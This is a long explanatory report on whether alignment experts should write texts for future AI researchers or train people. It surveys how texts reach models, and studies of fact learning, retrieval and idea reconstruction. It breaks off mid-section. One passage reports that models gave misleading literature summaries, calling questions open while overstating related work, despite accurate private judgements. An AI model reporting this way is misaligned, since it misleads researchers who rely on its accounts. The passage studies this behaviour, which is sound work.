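# Writing for Future AI Readers or Training Human Researchers: How the Payoffs Compare in AI Alignment

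## What is being compared, and how the question arose

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. AI systems now do part of it, and many researchers expect them to do much more within a few years. This has raised the practical question of whether the most experienced people should spend their time writing texts for those systems to learn from or training more people.

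Take a senior researcher who finds 500 free hours next year, about twelve and a half working weeks. She could use them to write down what AI systems will need in order to do alignment research well: which results hold up, which problems matter, what would count as solving them, what she tried and dropped. Or she could supervise newcomers. They would pick up some of the same material from her, along with things she has never put into words. (That unwritten know-how is *tacit knowledge*. The ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing is *research taste*, and it is hard to write down.)

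### The terms

Whatever she writes joins the *corpus*, the body of written alignment research, which includes papers, posts, notes, problem statements and records of failed attempts. Two sorts of AI system might use it. An *AI research assistant* helps a human researcher, who still sets the direction and judges the result. An *automated alignment researcher* is an AI agent that proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments largely by itself. Such agents already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set them to work on ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. A person working with an assistant can notice that it has misunderstood a term and correct it. An agent that works mostly alone for two days has only its training and whatever documents it finds, so a gap in the corpus presumably harms its work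 more.

*Timelines* are estimates of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability. They matter here mainly because of the *decision date*, after which further alignment research no longer changes the outcome. Nobody knows when that date is, or whether the cutoff will be sharp. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes one way to run out of time in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). AI systems might automate AI development first, and the rest of science only late in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. By then, researchers could have lost too much of the time they needed for alignment. Neither a student who becomes productive after the decision date nor a text that models first use after it would affect the outcome.

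### Three kinds of writing

"Writing for AI systems" covers at least three activities, and they draw on an expert's judgement to very different degrees.

One is curating and explaining existing results, which means collecting the papers and posts, picking out the sound ones, and setting out what each established. Models already do a good deal of this. The forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* presents a database that its maker built with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In the experiments reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), four "librarian" agents survey earlier methods before the researcher agents begin. The librarians can't find what experts know but haven't published, for example that a much-cited method stopped working when one of them tried it on a different model. If an expert spends time on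 curation, it is best spent writing down knowledge of this kind.

Stating problems precisely is a different job. It means writing down what the problem is, what a solver may use, and how anyone would recognise a solution. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, an essay on which research to delegate, gives an example of why this is harder than it sounds. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal workings. For a while, its researchers could explain perhaps 40–60% of a behaviour, by a standard measure, and get interesting-looking results, but the things they cared about plausibly lay in the 99% range or deeper. Their work wasn't wrong or faked, but they lacked a measure that tracked what they wanted to understand, and it took pushback from other researchers to change the field's direction. Thousands of AI agents given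 the same loosely stated problem would likely produce a very large number of respectable papers with the same shortcoming.

The same essay gives two tests for a problem. The first is whether it splits into pieces that would take a person hours rather than weeks, and the second is whether many agents can work on it in parallel without being held up by one central bottleneck. Much experimental work passes both tests, while theoretical work on the nature of intelligence mostly fails the second. An expert who finds a way to split such a theoretical problem helps the agents that work on it later, but she may find that nobody understands it well enough to split.

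The remaining kind of writing is *process data*, meaning records of how research was done, such as drafts, edit histories, meetings and dead ends. A 2023 proposal, *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, urged alignment researchers to start saving such records for future models. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern recommends something close to this in *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind today's chatbots). He advises writers to spend little time on the answer itself and more on how to reach it, including the dead ends and the plausible wrong answers, with the reason each is wrong. Saving an edit history takes almost no time, but turning a year of dead ends into something a stranger could learn from might take most of the 500 hours.

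So the value of writing, relative to training, depends on what is written. A model could summarise published papers overnight, but for now it mostly couldn't replace the hour a person spends writing a problem statement or describing an unpublished failure.

### From a task prize to a public debate

In spring 2022 the research organisation Ought, which was building an AI research tool called Elicit, tried to find out what AI systems could do for alignment researchers. Its *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered $200 to $2,000 for each accepted task, with a deadline of 31 May. Each entry had to describe the intended user and their goal, the types of input and output, and any documents to keep from the model, and had to include 2 to 20 worked examples. One sample task was to propose and criticise new ideas for Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of training a model to report what it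 knows about events that its observers can't see. The task excluded the results of an earlier prize on the same problem so that a model could not score well by looking them up.

A dispute over using AI systems to do alignment research lay behind the prize. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, favoured automating the research with sufficiently aligned AI systems, which could help produce better solutions. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with both. He argued that any system able to do world-saving alignment work would already be lethally powerful, so it made no sense to hope for one that was weak enough to be safe but still able to do that work.

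Ought suspected that the two sides might simply have different tasks in mind, which is why it wanted concrete ones. It also put the practical worry as a sum: if alignment is 70% easy work that AI can do and 30% hard work that it can't, the 30% is still the bottleneck. That sum bears on the senior researcher too. A text that speeds up only the easy part may save a great deal of labour and bring a solution hardly any closer. (Ought wanted the entries to specify the work and did not intend them for training models directly, so the prize is a forerunner of the problem statement more than of the training text.)

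The same year, Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues (2022) gathered alignment papers and forum posts into one dataset, which they regarded as the primary output of their project, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*. They also sorted the articles by content into five clusters. The cluster they labelled "alignment foundations" contained most of the field's seminal work. Comparatively few people wrote it, and most of it appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, with little connection to the more applied research. If only a few people hold a body of knowledge, writing it down and having one of them teach it both look more valuable. Volunteers at StampyAI, a project that answers questions about AI safety, have since taken over the software that builds the dataset. Kirchner also co-wrote the 2026 study of automated researchers with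 two others.

Some people in the same community wanted to be ready before better models arrived. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* (2022) covered using AI both to help alignment researchers and to generate alignment research. The plan was to have interfaces, engineers and a data pipeline in place, so that people would use these tools disproportionately for alignment in the first six months after a strong model's release.

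Two years later, *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024) reported that models were useful for programming but still produced "garbage" on mathematical and philosophical questions in technical safety. This was one researcher's impression, mostly of versions of Claude older than Claude 3, and it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The essay argued that some experts would have to spend a lot of time giving models specific feedback, both on facts and on how to be useful in a research conversation. One commenter blamed the shortage of training data in such a specialised field. Both the feedback and the data would come from the people who are also best placed to supervise new researchers.

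Meanwhile, writers outside the field had reached a similar idea in a different way. Gwern argued in 2024 that much of the value of writing now lies in getting it into language models. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted his remarks as *The wisdom of Gwern, why should you write?* (2024). In them, he asks writers whether their work is useful for a model to learn, and whether they would still be writing it if they knew that a model could do so in four years.

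Tyler Cowen, an economist and co-author of that blog, brought the idea to a larger public in January 2025 with a Bloomberg column, *If You Are Reading This, AI, Please Be Kind*. He advised anyone who writes to count AIs among their readers, if only to teach them things they don't know or to win them over to a point of view. In the excerpts he posted in *Should you be writing for the AIs?*, he also raised the hope of intellectual immortality. He offered as conjecture that models may favour writers who treat them as important, much as scholars cite those who cite them.

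In October 2025 the magazine The American Scholar published Dan Kagan-Kans's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, an essay on the trend of writing for AI. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and a joking name for a language model.) As far as Kagan-Kans could tell, all serious discussion of the subject goes back to Gwern. That may be true among essayists, but alignment researchers had been assembling material with AI helpers in mind since 2022, for the narrower purpose of getting research done. Kagan-Kans mainly asks whether a writer's influence on today's models will grow as later models build on them or fade as models come to reason for themselves, and he leaves the question open.

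Kagan-Kans passes on Cowen's advice that someone writing for AIs can leave out entry-level background, because the models already have it. This matters more to the senior researcher than the talk of influence, because newcomers need that background. One good text will sometimes serve both audiences, but the better she fits it to a model, the less useful it is likely to be to a beginner.

### Teaching, persuading, being modelled

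The blogger Scott Alexander responded to the American Scholar essay in *Writing For The AIs* and distinguished three purposes that the discussion had conflated. A writer may want to help AIs learn what she knows, to convince them with arguments, or to help them model her in enough detail to recreate or simulate her later.

Alexander doubts that persuasion will work. On sensitive subjects such as religion, he expects the training companies use to shape a model's behaviour to outweigh anything in the text it has read. Without that training, one essay would barely affect a model that averages over everything ever written, and a superintelligent model that thinks the question through for itself would get far beyond the essay. Persuasion would require a case between these two in which a good essay still matters, and he doesn't see which theory of AI motivation would provide one. He has no practical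 objection to being modelled, but it gives him the creeps.

The choice between writing and training concerns only the first purpose, teaching AIs what one knows. An alignment researcher might have good reasons to try to shift a future system's values, but the benefit would be in how that system behaves, and supervising students is not another way to get it. Teaching a model and teaching a person both aim at more and better alignment research, so one can at least try to compare them. Process data, such as a researcher's drafts and meetings, is a borderline case because a model trained on it may learn to imitate her. It counts as teaching as long as the aim is to pass on how she works rather than to recreate her. Alexander considers even teaching AIs good work "with a time limit".

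### What the answer turns on

For the researcher with 500 hours, the comparison depends on four quantities. The first is whether the AI systems that do alignment research read the text at all, either during their training or while they work. The second is how much better the text makes their research than it would have been with everything else they had available.

The third is how long it takes before models no longer need the text because they can work out its content about as easily as they can read it. That point is the text's *reconstruction date*. Gwern's question about four years includes a guess at this date, but the guess alone can't settle the comparison, which also depends on how far away the decision date is. A text that is useful for only two years may be well worth writing if those are the two years before the decision date. If the decision date is twenty years away, the alternative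 to writing the same text is training students who would have time for whole careers.

The fourth quantity is how much more research her students would produce before the decision date than they would have produced without her. If a gifted newcomer would have found another good supervisor within a month, her 500 hours added little, however good the newcomer's later papers turn out to be.

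## How a text reaches an AI system that does research

Suppose the senior researcher writes a three-page note explaining why a much-cited method for detecting deception stopped working when she tried it on a second model. Nobody else has published this. She posts the note on her own website.

An AI agent could learn the note's contents in three ways. Its developer may have included the note in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large collection of text. Someone may train a finished model further on a chosen collection that contains the note. Or the agent may find and read the note while it works, which is called *retrieval*.

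### Pretraining

First, a crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, has to fetch the page. The developer's software then strips menus and layout, removes duplicates and discards pages that score badly on its quality filters. The developer adds the remaining text to a training mix that includes books, code and papers. Training takes weeks or months. Later stages turn the resulting text predictor into a usable assistant, which the developer then tests and releases.

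Every model has a *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training text ends, and a page posted even a day later can't be included until another pretraining run. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, needed papers that leading models could not have seen in training. Papers with no public version before July 2026 were recent enough for all six models he tested that autumn. A researcher writing for future models can expect a delay of at least several months before a new page reaches one, and more than a year would not be surprising.

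Her page may also fail to reach the AI system. Gwern says the usual causes are login walls like those of Twitter and Facebook, a robots.txt file that bans AI crawlers from the whole site, and pages that appear only after a browser has spent twenty seconds running JavaScript. He rates LessWrong, a forum that carries much alignment writing, as reasonably accessible. Long quotations are also a risk, because software that looks for duplicated text may delete the entire essay that contains them. An annotated guide to the alignment literature that quotes many papers at length might be deleted this way. Gwern wrote most of this around 2024, calls it speculation and doesn't estimate how often pages are lost.

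Gwern advises writers to put the verdict before the example, which applies directly to records of failed research. A model in pretraining predicts text in order, so if a wrong argument comes first and the correction three paragraphs later, the model learns to predict the wrong argument as though it were right. Telling a dead end in chronological order creates this problem, so the researcher would do better to open with "this failed, and here is why". Gwern also suspects that models treat what they read in fiction as true only inside the story, which is a concern for alignment, where writers often use parables.

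### Why one mention is seldom enough

Even if the note survives all of this, the model may not learn its content. In pretraining, each passage leads to a slight adjustment of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Training on billions of other passages then adjusts the same weights in other directions. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each exposure to a fact raised its probability slightly, but the gain decayed unless the fact appeared again.

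Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. They invented 20,000 people with six facts each, such as a birth date and an employer, and scattered their biographies through educational web text, some once and others up to 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at roughly 10 exposures to 80% at roughly 100.

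Lu and Zhang were mainly interested in 4-bit arithmetic, a way of making training cheaper. With it, the model needed about 50% more exposures on web text, while overall prediction error rose by only 2%. A developer who judged the method by that error alone would hardly notice that the model had become worse at rare facts.

These models had only about 40 million parameters. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters learned invented facts quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. This fits an earlier result by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found near-perfect memorisation of artificial text at 1,000 exposures. But frequency doesn't fully determine what a model learns and retains. In *LMEnt* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model learned about 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together only one to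 ten times, and forgot about 5% of the facts where they had appeared together more than a thousand times.

Frontier models are far larger and probably need fewer exposures, but none of these experiments measures how many fewer. The closest evidence is a memory check by Zyskind, who asked models which published paper answers a given research question, without letting them search or giving them any papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra named the right paper for 26 of 40 questions and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 28. When the answering paper was absent from its reading list, Astra still recognised that someone had studied the question in 92% of the cases where it remembered the paper, and in 21% of the others. But these were published papers, mostly in machine learning, which other papers cite and discuss. A model may also remember that a paper exists without remembering the details of its experiments.

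Discussion by other people counts towards the exposures. Goedecke, in *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, points out that models are trained on far more text about a well-known blog post than on the post itself. His example is "glue work", a blogger's term for underrated coordination work, which GPT-5 uses unprompted. So pretraining is best at passing on ideas that already circulate widely, but the note is about a failure nobody else has mentioned. To get it into the weights, having a few dozen people discuss it would probably help more than another week of polishing the note.

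### Further training on a chosen collection

A developer, or anyone using a model with public weights, can further train a finished model on documents they select, such as the dataset of alignment papers and posts begun in 2022. Web-wide filters matter little here because a person chooses the documents. The delay could shrink to the weeks it takes to prepare the data and to train and test the model. The result then depends on whether somebody includes the note and how they turn it into training examples.

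O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a small open model on twenty invented facts, one after another. A typical fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the model either on the same statement in two formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences, and contrasts with what people normally believe. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the earlier facts when trained on repeated statements, and 46% when trained on varied examples.

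Variety also affected whether the model could use a fact. Lenient grading accepted a bare statement of the fact, while strict grading required the answer to the question. After one round of repeated statements, the model scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading. It could often recite that Zorvathine melts when cooled but not say how to melt some. Varied examples cut the difference to 3 or 4 points.

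How well the model retained an old fact depended mostly on how later training presented new ones. The model still answered 44–48% of questions about the original fact when ten later facts were presented in varied form, but 8–9% when they were presented as repeated statements, however well it had learned the original. Preparing the note carefully therefore gives little protection against careless training afterwards.

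A language model wrote the varied examples in this experiment, so the researcher needs to state her finding only once and can leave the restatements to a machine. The results are still poor next to the simplest alternative. When O'Neill and colleagues put the fact into the prompt of the original, unmodified model, it answered 91% of questions correctly. (That figure uses the lenient grading. A developer would also normally train on a whole collection at once, which probably causes less forgetting than adding facts one by one.)

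### Retrieval

An agent given the fact in its prompt doesn't have to search for it. Otherwise, it must suspect that something relevant exists, think of a query, pick the note out of the results, open it, and read the right part. It can find the note once a search engine has indexed it, which may take hours or days, or open it immediately if somebody provides the link. The note can be newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, and one clear statement can be enough.

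An agent misses a text if it can't load the page, but I would guess agents miss more texts because they never run a search that would find them.

An agent about to use the much-cited method has no particular reason to check whether it fails on other models. If the researcher has coined a name for the failure, the agent won't know to search for that name. A plain title that contains the method's usual name would help. Some systems, such as those with "librarian" agents, always search for earlier methods, but how much this improves the results has to be tested by experiment.

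Retrieval weakens the case for writing early. If pretraining were the only route, a researcher who expected the important models in 2028 would need to publish by about 2027 and leave time for others to repeat what she wrote. With retrieval, she could publish a week before the models arrived. By then she would know more about what agents get wrong, and a model could draft much of the text. A student who started training that late wouldn't be ready to help, so someone who plans both to train people and to write has a reason to train people first.

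While she waits, however, agents may repeat a failure she could have warned them about. People also forget their dead ends, and meeting notes can't be recovered later if nobody kept them. The routes also complement each other, since an agent that partly recalls a finding from training can tell what to search for.

### Whether an AI reader notices what is new

An agent that finds the note can still misread it. *Writing science that humans and machines can read* (Parkinson, 2026) describes a project that used language models to extract information from papers on pesticides and bees. The models summarised the main findings very well, but they did not reliably distinguish the species a paper had tested from those it only mentioned. In papers with several experiments, they often matched a method with the wrong finding. An agent reading an alignment paper could similarly credit a method with success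 on a model that appears only in the related-work section.

Zyskind's study tested whether AI models recognize that a research question is still open. Errors about this matter most when the point of a text is that something is new or unsolved. He took 40 research questions from the highest-rated papers at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling and kept the models from finding those papers. Reviewers had accepted the work as new, so the right answer was that nobody had yet studied the question. Each model first received an ordinary request from a researcher who wanted to check the literature before starting a project. In a fresh session, with the same retrieved papers, it then had to answer yes or no to whether the question had been studied. Two AI models labelled each ordinary answer by whether it called the question studied, called it open, or hedged.

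| Model | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% |

The models rarely wrote that someone had already answered the question. More often they called it open but described related work as having mostly answered it. They made 43 claims that a cited paper answered the question or came close, and 34 were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. When a paper had answered the question and the models had access to it, 88–100% of their ordinary answers plainly identified the question as answered.

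Closely related earlier work seems to cause much of the hedging. On a separate set of open questions, Zyskind replaced the closest earlier paper with one that only shared the topic, and the share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%. Across 22 models with identical reading lists, more capable models tended to judge more accurately (correlation 0.65), but their ordinary answers also tended to differ more from their judgements (0.81).

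Building the answer from the model's own yes-or-no verdict and its separate checks of the cited papers raised Astra's plain reporting from 8% to 95%. Telling the models to begin with their verdict did much less, raising the average across the six models from 52% to 63% with shared reading lists.

The questions came mostly from machine learning, AI models did the labelling, and Zyskind tested advice to a person rather than agents that choose their own experiments. Such an agent might act on its accurate judgement and never write the misleading summary. But where one agent surveys the literature and others act on its survey, the others may see only the summary. The researcher could try to prevent a misleading summary by naming the closest earlier result in her note and stating what that result leaves open. This takes little effort, though Zyskind did not test whether it helps.

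### Papers for both kinds of reader

Several people have proposed changing the paper itself. Parkinson proposes that each paper carry a machine-readable summary of what the study examined, how, and with what numerical results. A language model would draft the summary and the authors would correct it. Lin (2026), in *Restructuring scientific papers for human and AI readers*, would put the findings first for hurried human readers and attach a package of code, annotations and data that AI systems can query and rerun. An earlier version of the proposal, *Writing Science for Human Readers and AI Systems*, called for "structured appendices" for this purpose. The Transmitter's *The next unit of science* describes OpenEval, a system from Lior Pachter's team at the California Institute of Technology, which breaks papers into individual claims, links each claim to its evidence, and evaluates that evidence.

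*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes the biggest change and has the most data. It would replace each research paper with a folder of files for agents, called the Agent-Native Research Artifact, from which an agent could still generate an ordinary paper for people. The folder holds the claims and reasoning, the code with all its settings, a branching record of what the researchers tried, and the raw results behind each claim.

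Their argument starts from what ordinary papers omit. Experts had listed 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers, and the papers fully specified only 45% of them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the new format instead of the usual paper and code, the share of 450 questions about research projects that it answered correctly rose from 72.4% to 93.7%, and its success rate at reproducing results rose from 57.4% to 64.4%.

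Those gains reflect both better layout and more information, because Liu and colleagues built the folders partly from the experts' lists and from transcripts of failed runs, which the comparison agents did not get. Results by question type help separate the two effects. On questions whose answers were already in the text of the 23 papers, accuracy rose from 89.8% to 96.7%. On questions about failed attempts, it rose from 15.7% to 81.4%. Layout seems to add a few points, and content that the authors would otherwise have left out seems to add much more.

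Better models will probably make the layout work unnecessary, at least for authors. Liu and colleagues already use a model to convert old papers into their format. Gwern expects captions and citations to matter less as models learn to see images and look up claims. Goedecke advises against changing one's style for AI readers, since there is little reason to think it works. Missing content is harder to fix, because a more capable model would still have to work out what the authors had left out. Paper2Agent, a system that turns papers into working AI tools, succeeded with 74 of 100 papers in computational biology, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Научные статьи превратили в ИИ-агентов* (2026). Missing code or data was among the main reasons for failure.

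A record of failed attempts may sometimes hold back a model that is stronger than the ones that made them. Liu and colleagues gave agents either a record of earlier failures or a conventional write-up and had them try to improve on a reference solution in five open-ended tasks. With the record, Sonnet 4.6 made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. On the other two, it kept to the approaches in the record, while the agent without the record found something better, in one case by compressing the input to 8-bit integers. The older Sonnet 4.5 did better with the record on those same two tasks. These results come from only a handful of runs. Liu and colleagues suggest marking each entry with the class of model that produced it, so that stronger successors can give it less weight.

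They also describe software that collects such records from a researcher's ordinary conversations with her coding agent. If it works as intended, she could keep much of her process data without spending many of her 500 hours on it, and use the time saved to check what the software recorded.

### How much AI research one text will touch

The share of AI research work that a text touches is roughly the share of tasks to which it is relevant, multiplied by the chance that an agent on such a task has its content and by the chance that the agent understands it correctly. To use invented figures for the note, if one alignment task in 200 involves the method, agents find the note 30% of the time, and they read it correctly 80% of the time, it touches about one task in 800. If the people who run the agents add the note to the standard reading for that method without changing it, and 95% of the agents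 then see it, the figure rises to about one in 260.

Relevance limits the share of the work a text can affect more than anything else does. A warning about one method can affect only the work that uses that method, whereas every agent on a large project may read the problem statement or the rules for judging success. Only a few texts can fill those roles, and the people who run the agents will largely decide which ones do. Most alignment writing, including good writing, will probably affect only a small fraction of the work, so an expert who writes for AI systems should find out who assembles the agents' instructions and reading lists before she spends 500 hours on a text.

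## What capable models could work out without the text

An agent that reads the senior researcher's note gains only what it wouldn't have worked out on its own. If the agent would have reached the same conclusion in a few minutes, the note made no difference, no matter how clear it was or how many agents read it.

### The case that explanations will soon be redundant

In *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander argues that teaching AIs will be useful only for a limited time. For now, AIs need him to review the evidence on a topic and summarise it well, but he expects that in a few years they will do this equally well without him.

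This objection is stronger in alignment research than in blogging. The AI systems that would use a guide to the field are the ones capable of doing research in it, and reviewing the literature is among the easier parts of research. A model that could use the guide well could therefore probably write its own. The model's guide wouldn't need to resemble the human one. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, argued that if an AI can produce any number of essays that are on average as useful as his, his own add nothing for it, even if no two essays are alike.

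Another commenter replied that AI starts below human level and has to learn, possibly in part from human text, before it becomes superintelligent. The period in between matters most for alignment, because AI systems could then do much of the research before the decision date. Even an agent that could work something out may be better off reading it, just as mathematicians look up theorems they could prove.

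A third commenter doubted that AIs will write equally good summaries so soon. The best explainers usually make sense of evidence with tacit knowledge or personal experience that they haven't written down. An explanation is also an argument about what is important in the evidence. Making that argument requires caring about things, which the commenter thinks AIs aren't good at.

I find the point about experience convincing, but it supports a narrower kind of writing than the summaries Alexander has in mind. When an experienced researcher writes that a result probably won't hold on larger models, she may be drawing on a dozen small failures that appear in no paper, so a model that has only the papers lacks them. She should therefore record those failures and let a model write the summary around them. Agents that run thousands of experiments will also gather their own experience.

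Alexander gives no evidence for "a few years". In Zyskind's tests, models gave misleading accounts of the literature, which suggests that a human reviewer still has something to add. That may not be true for long, since Zyskind could largely correct one model's accounts without improving the model itself.

### When working it out is as cheap as reading it

*Reconstruction* means that a model works out for itself what it would have learned from a human-written text. The reconstruction date is when models can do this with about as little compute as reading the text would take, which may be long after they first become able to do it.

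Suppose an attempt at the answer takes *a* units of work, checking it takes *v*, and a share *p* of attempts is right. If the attempts are independent and the check is reliable, an agent needs an average of (*a* + *v*) / *p* units of work to find and confirm the right answer. The reconstruction date comes when this average has fallen to the work needed to find, read and verify the text.

In an invented example, each attempt to reconstruct a result costs $1 and one in five is right, while reading the text costs $5. If checking each answer costs another $1, reconstruction costs $10 on average. A better model that is right half the time reduces that to $4, so the text is no longer worth reading. But better models do less to lower the price of an experiment than to raise the share of correct attempts. If each check requires a $50 experiment, the same improvement only lowers the cost from $255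 to $102, and reading is still far cheaper.

Even if many agents read the text, it may save only one reconstruction of the answer, plus the time that would have passed before anyone attempted it, because the first agent to work out the answer could record it where the others can find it. The text saves more when agents work for competing companies that don't share results, or when nobody keeps negative results.

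### Three sorts of knowledge

A model can recover some knowledge by reasoning from what is already public. This includes explanations of known results, surveys, proofs, objections to an argument, and ideas that follow from earlier papers.

The agent can recover other knowledge only by repeating experiments. These take computing time, and some require access to a model that its developer keeps private. The agent must also think to run the right experiment.

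A capable model can't recover knowledge that existed only in somebody's memory, such as an observation nobody recorded, the reason a team abandoned an approach, or what a researcher meant by a vaguely worded problem.

Most texts contain some information that a capable model could work out for itself and some that it couldn't. For example, an agent could rediscover the failure reported in the note about the method for detecting deception by running the method on a second model, and could then perhaps reason its way to an explanation. But without the note, it couldn't find out that the researcher had first tried three repairs and had given up on the most promising one only because her grant ended.

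### Recovering an idea from a reading list

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models recover ideas by reasoning, though its benchmark covers only part of what "reconstruction" means in this report. The researchers used 643 papers, 120 from the machine learning conference ICML and the rest from five Nature journals in astronomy, chemistry, materials, medicine and physics. For each paper, they collected the titles and abstracts of the earlier works it cited and replaced their names with numbers. Seven models without web access each proposed five ideas from this list. Other models then judged whether each idea matched the real paper's title and abstract.

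Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 13.3% of its ideas matching on average across the six fields. In machine learning, the field closest to most alignment research, its rate was only 8.2%, and no other model did better.

Chen and colleagues then had the four strongest models criticise one another's ideas and revise their own. They ran a tournament to choose five of the 20 resulting ideas. On average, 36.0% of the winning ideas matched, from 22.9% in machine learning to 41.6% in medicine.

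The tournament hardly increased the share of papers for which at least one of the five ideas matched, from 55.1% for the best single models to 57.1%. On those papers, though, the number of matches among the five rose from one or two to about three. So a single model often had the right idea on its list along with several others, but lacked a way to identify which one to pursue. A perfect judge choosing any five of the 20 unrevised ideas would have reached 44.5%, while choosing at random gave about 12%. Choosing well takes research taste, and a text that reports which idea worked saves an agent from testing the others.

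Chen and colleagues also gave the models a large hint by supplying each paper's references. Researchers had chosen those references when they already knew the paper's idea, so the list left out thousands of irrelevant papers and brought together the ones that led to the idea. An agent working on an open problem has no such list. An expert who can tell which scattered papers belong together on an unsolved problem may therefore contribute more than the low opinion of summaries would suggest, at least until models can assemble the list themselves.

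Memory doesn't seem to explain most of the matches. The latest knowledge cutoff among the models was 22 March 2026, though this date is partly an estimate. For the 236 papers that first became public after it, the tournament's match rate was still 31.1% and the best single model's was 12.4%. The size of the tournament's advantage is less certain. Its winning ideas were about twice as long as the single models' ideas, which may have made them easier to match, and the AI judges differed in how lenient they were. Chen and colleagues haven't yet compared the AI judges' verdicts with human judges' verdicts.

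### Solving the problem another way

A model that misses the published idea may still solve the problem. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) measured separately whether models solved the problem and whether they found the published idea. The study turned the abstracts of 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference, into problem statements without the solutions. Models proposed solutions from memory alone and revised them after criticism from themselves or another model.

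An AI judge rated proposals from the best solver, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, feasible and complete for more than 70% of problems. The proposals matched the published approach for at most 19% of problems. Mishra and colleagues also asked 20 AI researchers to compare proposals with published solutions on newer problems, without telling them which was which. Leaving out ties, they thought the AI proposal was more likely to solve the problem in 73.5% of comparisons.

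However, nobody ran the proposals, while the published methods had been tested in experiments. The proposals had also been revised repeatedly to satisfy a critic, which probably helped them look convincing on paper. The researchers also often disagreed with one another.

If even half of these proposals worked, a text describing a method would lose much of its value, because a model that invents another good method can use that instead. A text reporting a fact, such as whether a detection method fails on a second model, is harder to replace because a different fact wouldn't answer the same question.

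Mishra and colleagues also found that the models handled familiar methods well but missed ideas borrowed from a distant field. On a problem about memory for hierarchical data, two models independently arrived at the published solution, which extended a known type of memory network to curved space. On a problem about speeding up AI agents that act one step at a time, the published solution came from processor design, where a chip starts on a likely next step before it knows whether the step is needed. The models instead suggested storing earlier results and using faster code. An expert who knows of such a connection could write something these models would probably not have found, though all were open models from 2025 or earlier.

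Another test, relevant to problem statements, used 2,645 research problems, each with ten grading criteria written by experts. For the machine learning problems, a model's own criteria covered about 70% of the experts' criteria. Those it missed were mostly specific to the problem, such as a required technique, a constraint of the domain or the benchmark for validating the result. Revising plans against the experts' criteria raised scores by 23–26%, compared with 2–4% for the better methods that didn't use them. This gain doesn't show that the research would go better, because plans score higher when the planner has seen the criteria. But a problem statement exists partly to tell a solver how others will judge the answer, and the models couldn't reliably guess that.

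### Models that have read only old text

With modern papers, it is hard to be sure that a model isn't remembering the answer. Training a model only on text from before a discovery would avoid this. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter or Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

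These projects have not yet reported an answer. *GPT-1905*, the model card for a smaller model with 3.29 billion parameters and a cutoff just before special relativity, gives only training details. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a step towards training a similar model to make discoveries, but it also reports no results.

Levine and colleagues report a small success in programming. Their models had read nothing about digital computers, but after seeing some example Python programs, they wrote a few correct new ones. All were single lines or slight changes to the examples. In one, the model changed a plus sign to a minus, which turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

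Later text is also hard to keep out. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War, and the standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900. Scanning errors make old books much harder to learn from, too. We could therefore conclude little about today's far larger models if a model like these failed to rediscover relativity, but a success without leaked text would be strong evidence that reasoning alone can recover a great deal.

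### Repeating the experiments

Reasoning can suggest that a detection method might fail on another model, but someone has to run the method on that model to find out. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether agents could recover experimental findings. They gave agents the main question from each of three papers that ICLR had selected for talks, along with the means to study it, such as a trained model to examine. They withheld the findings and disabled web access.

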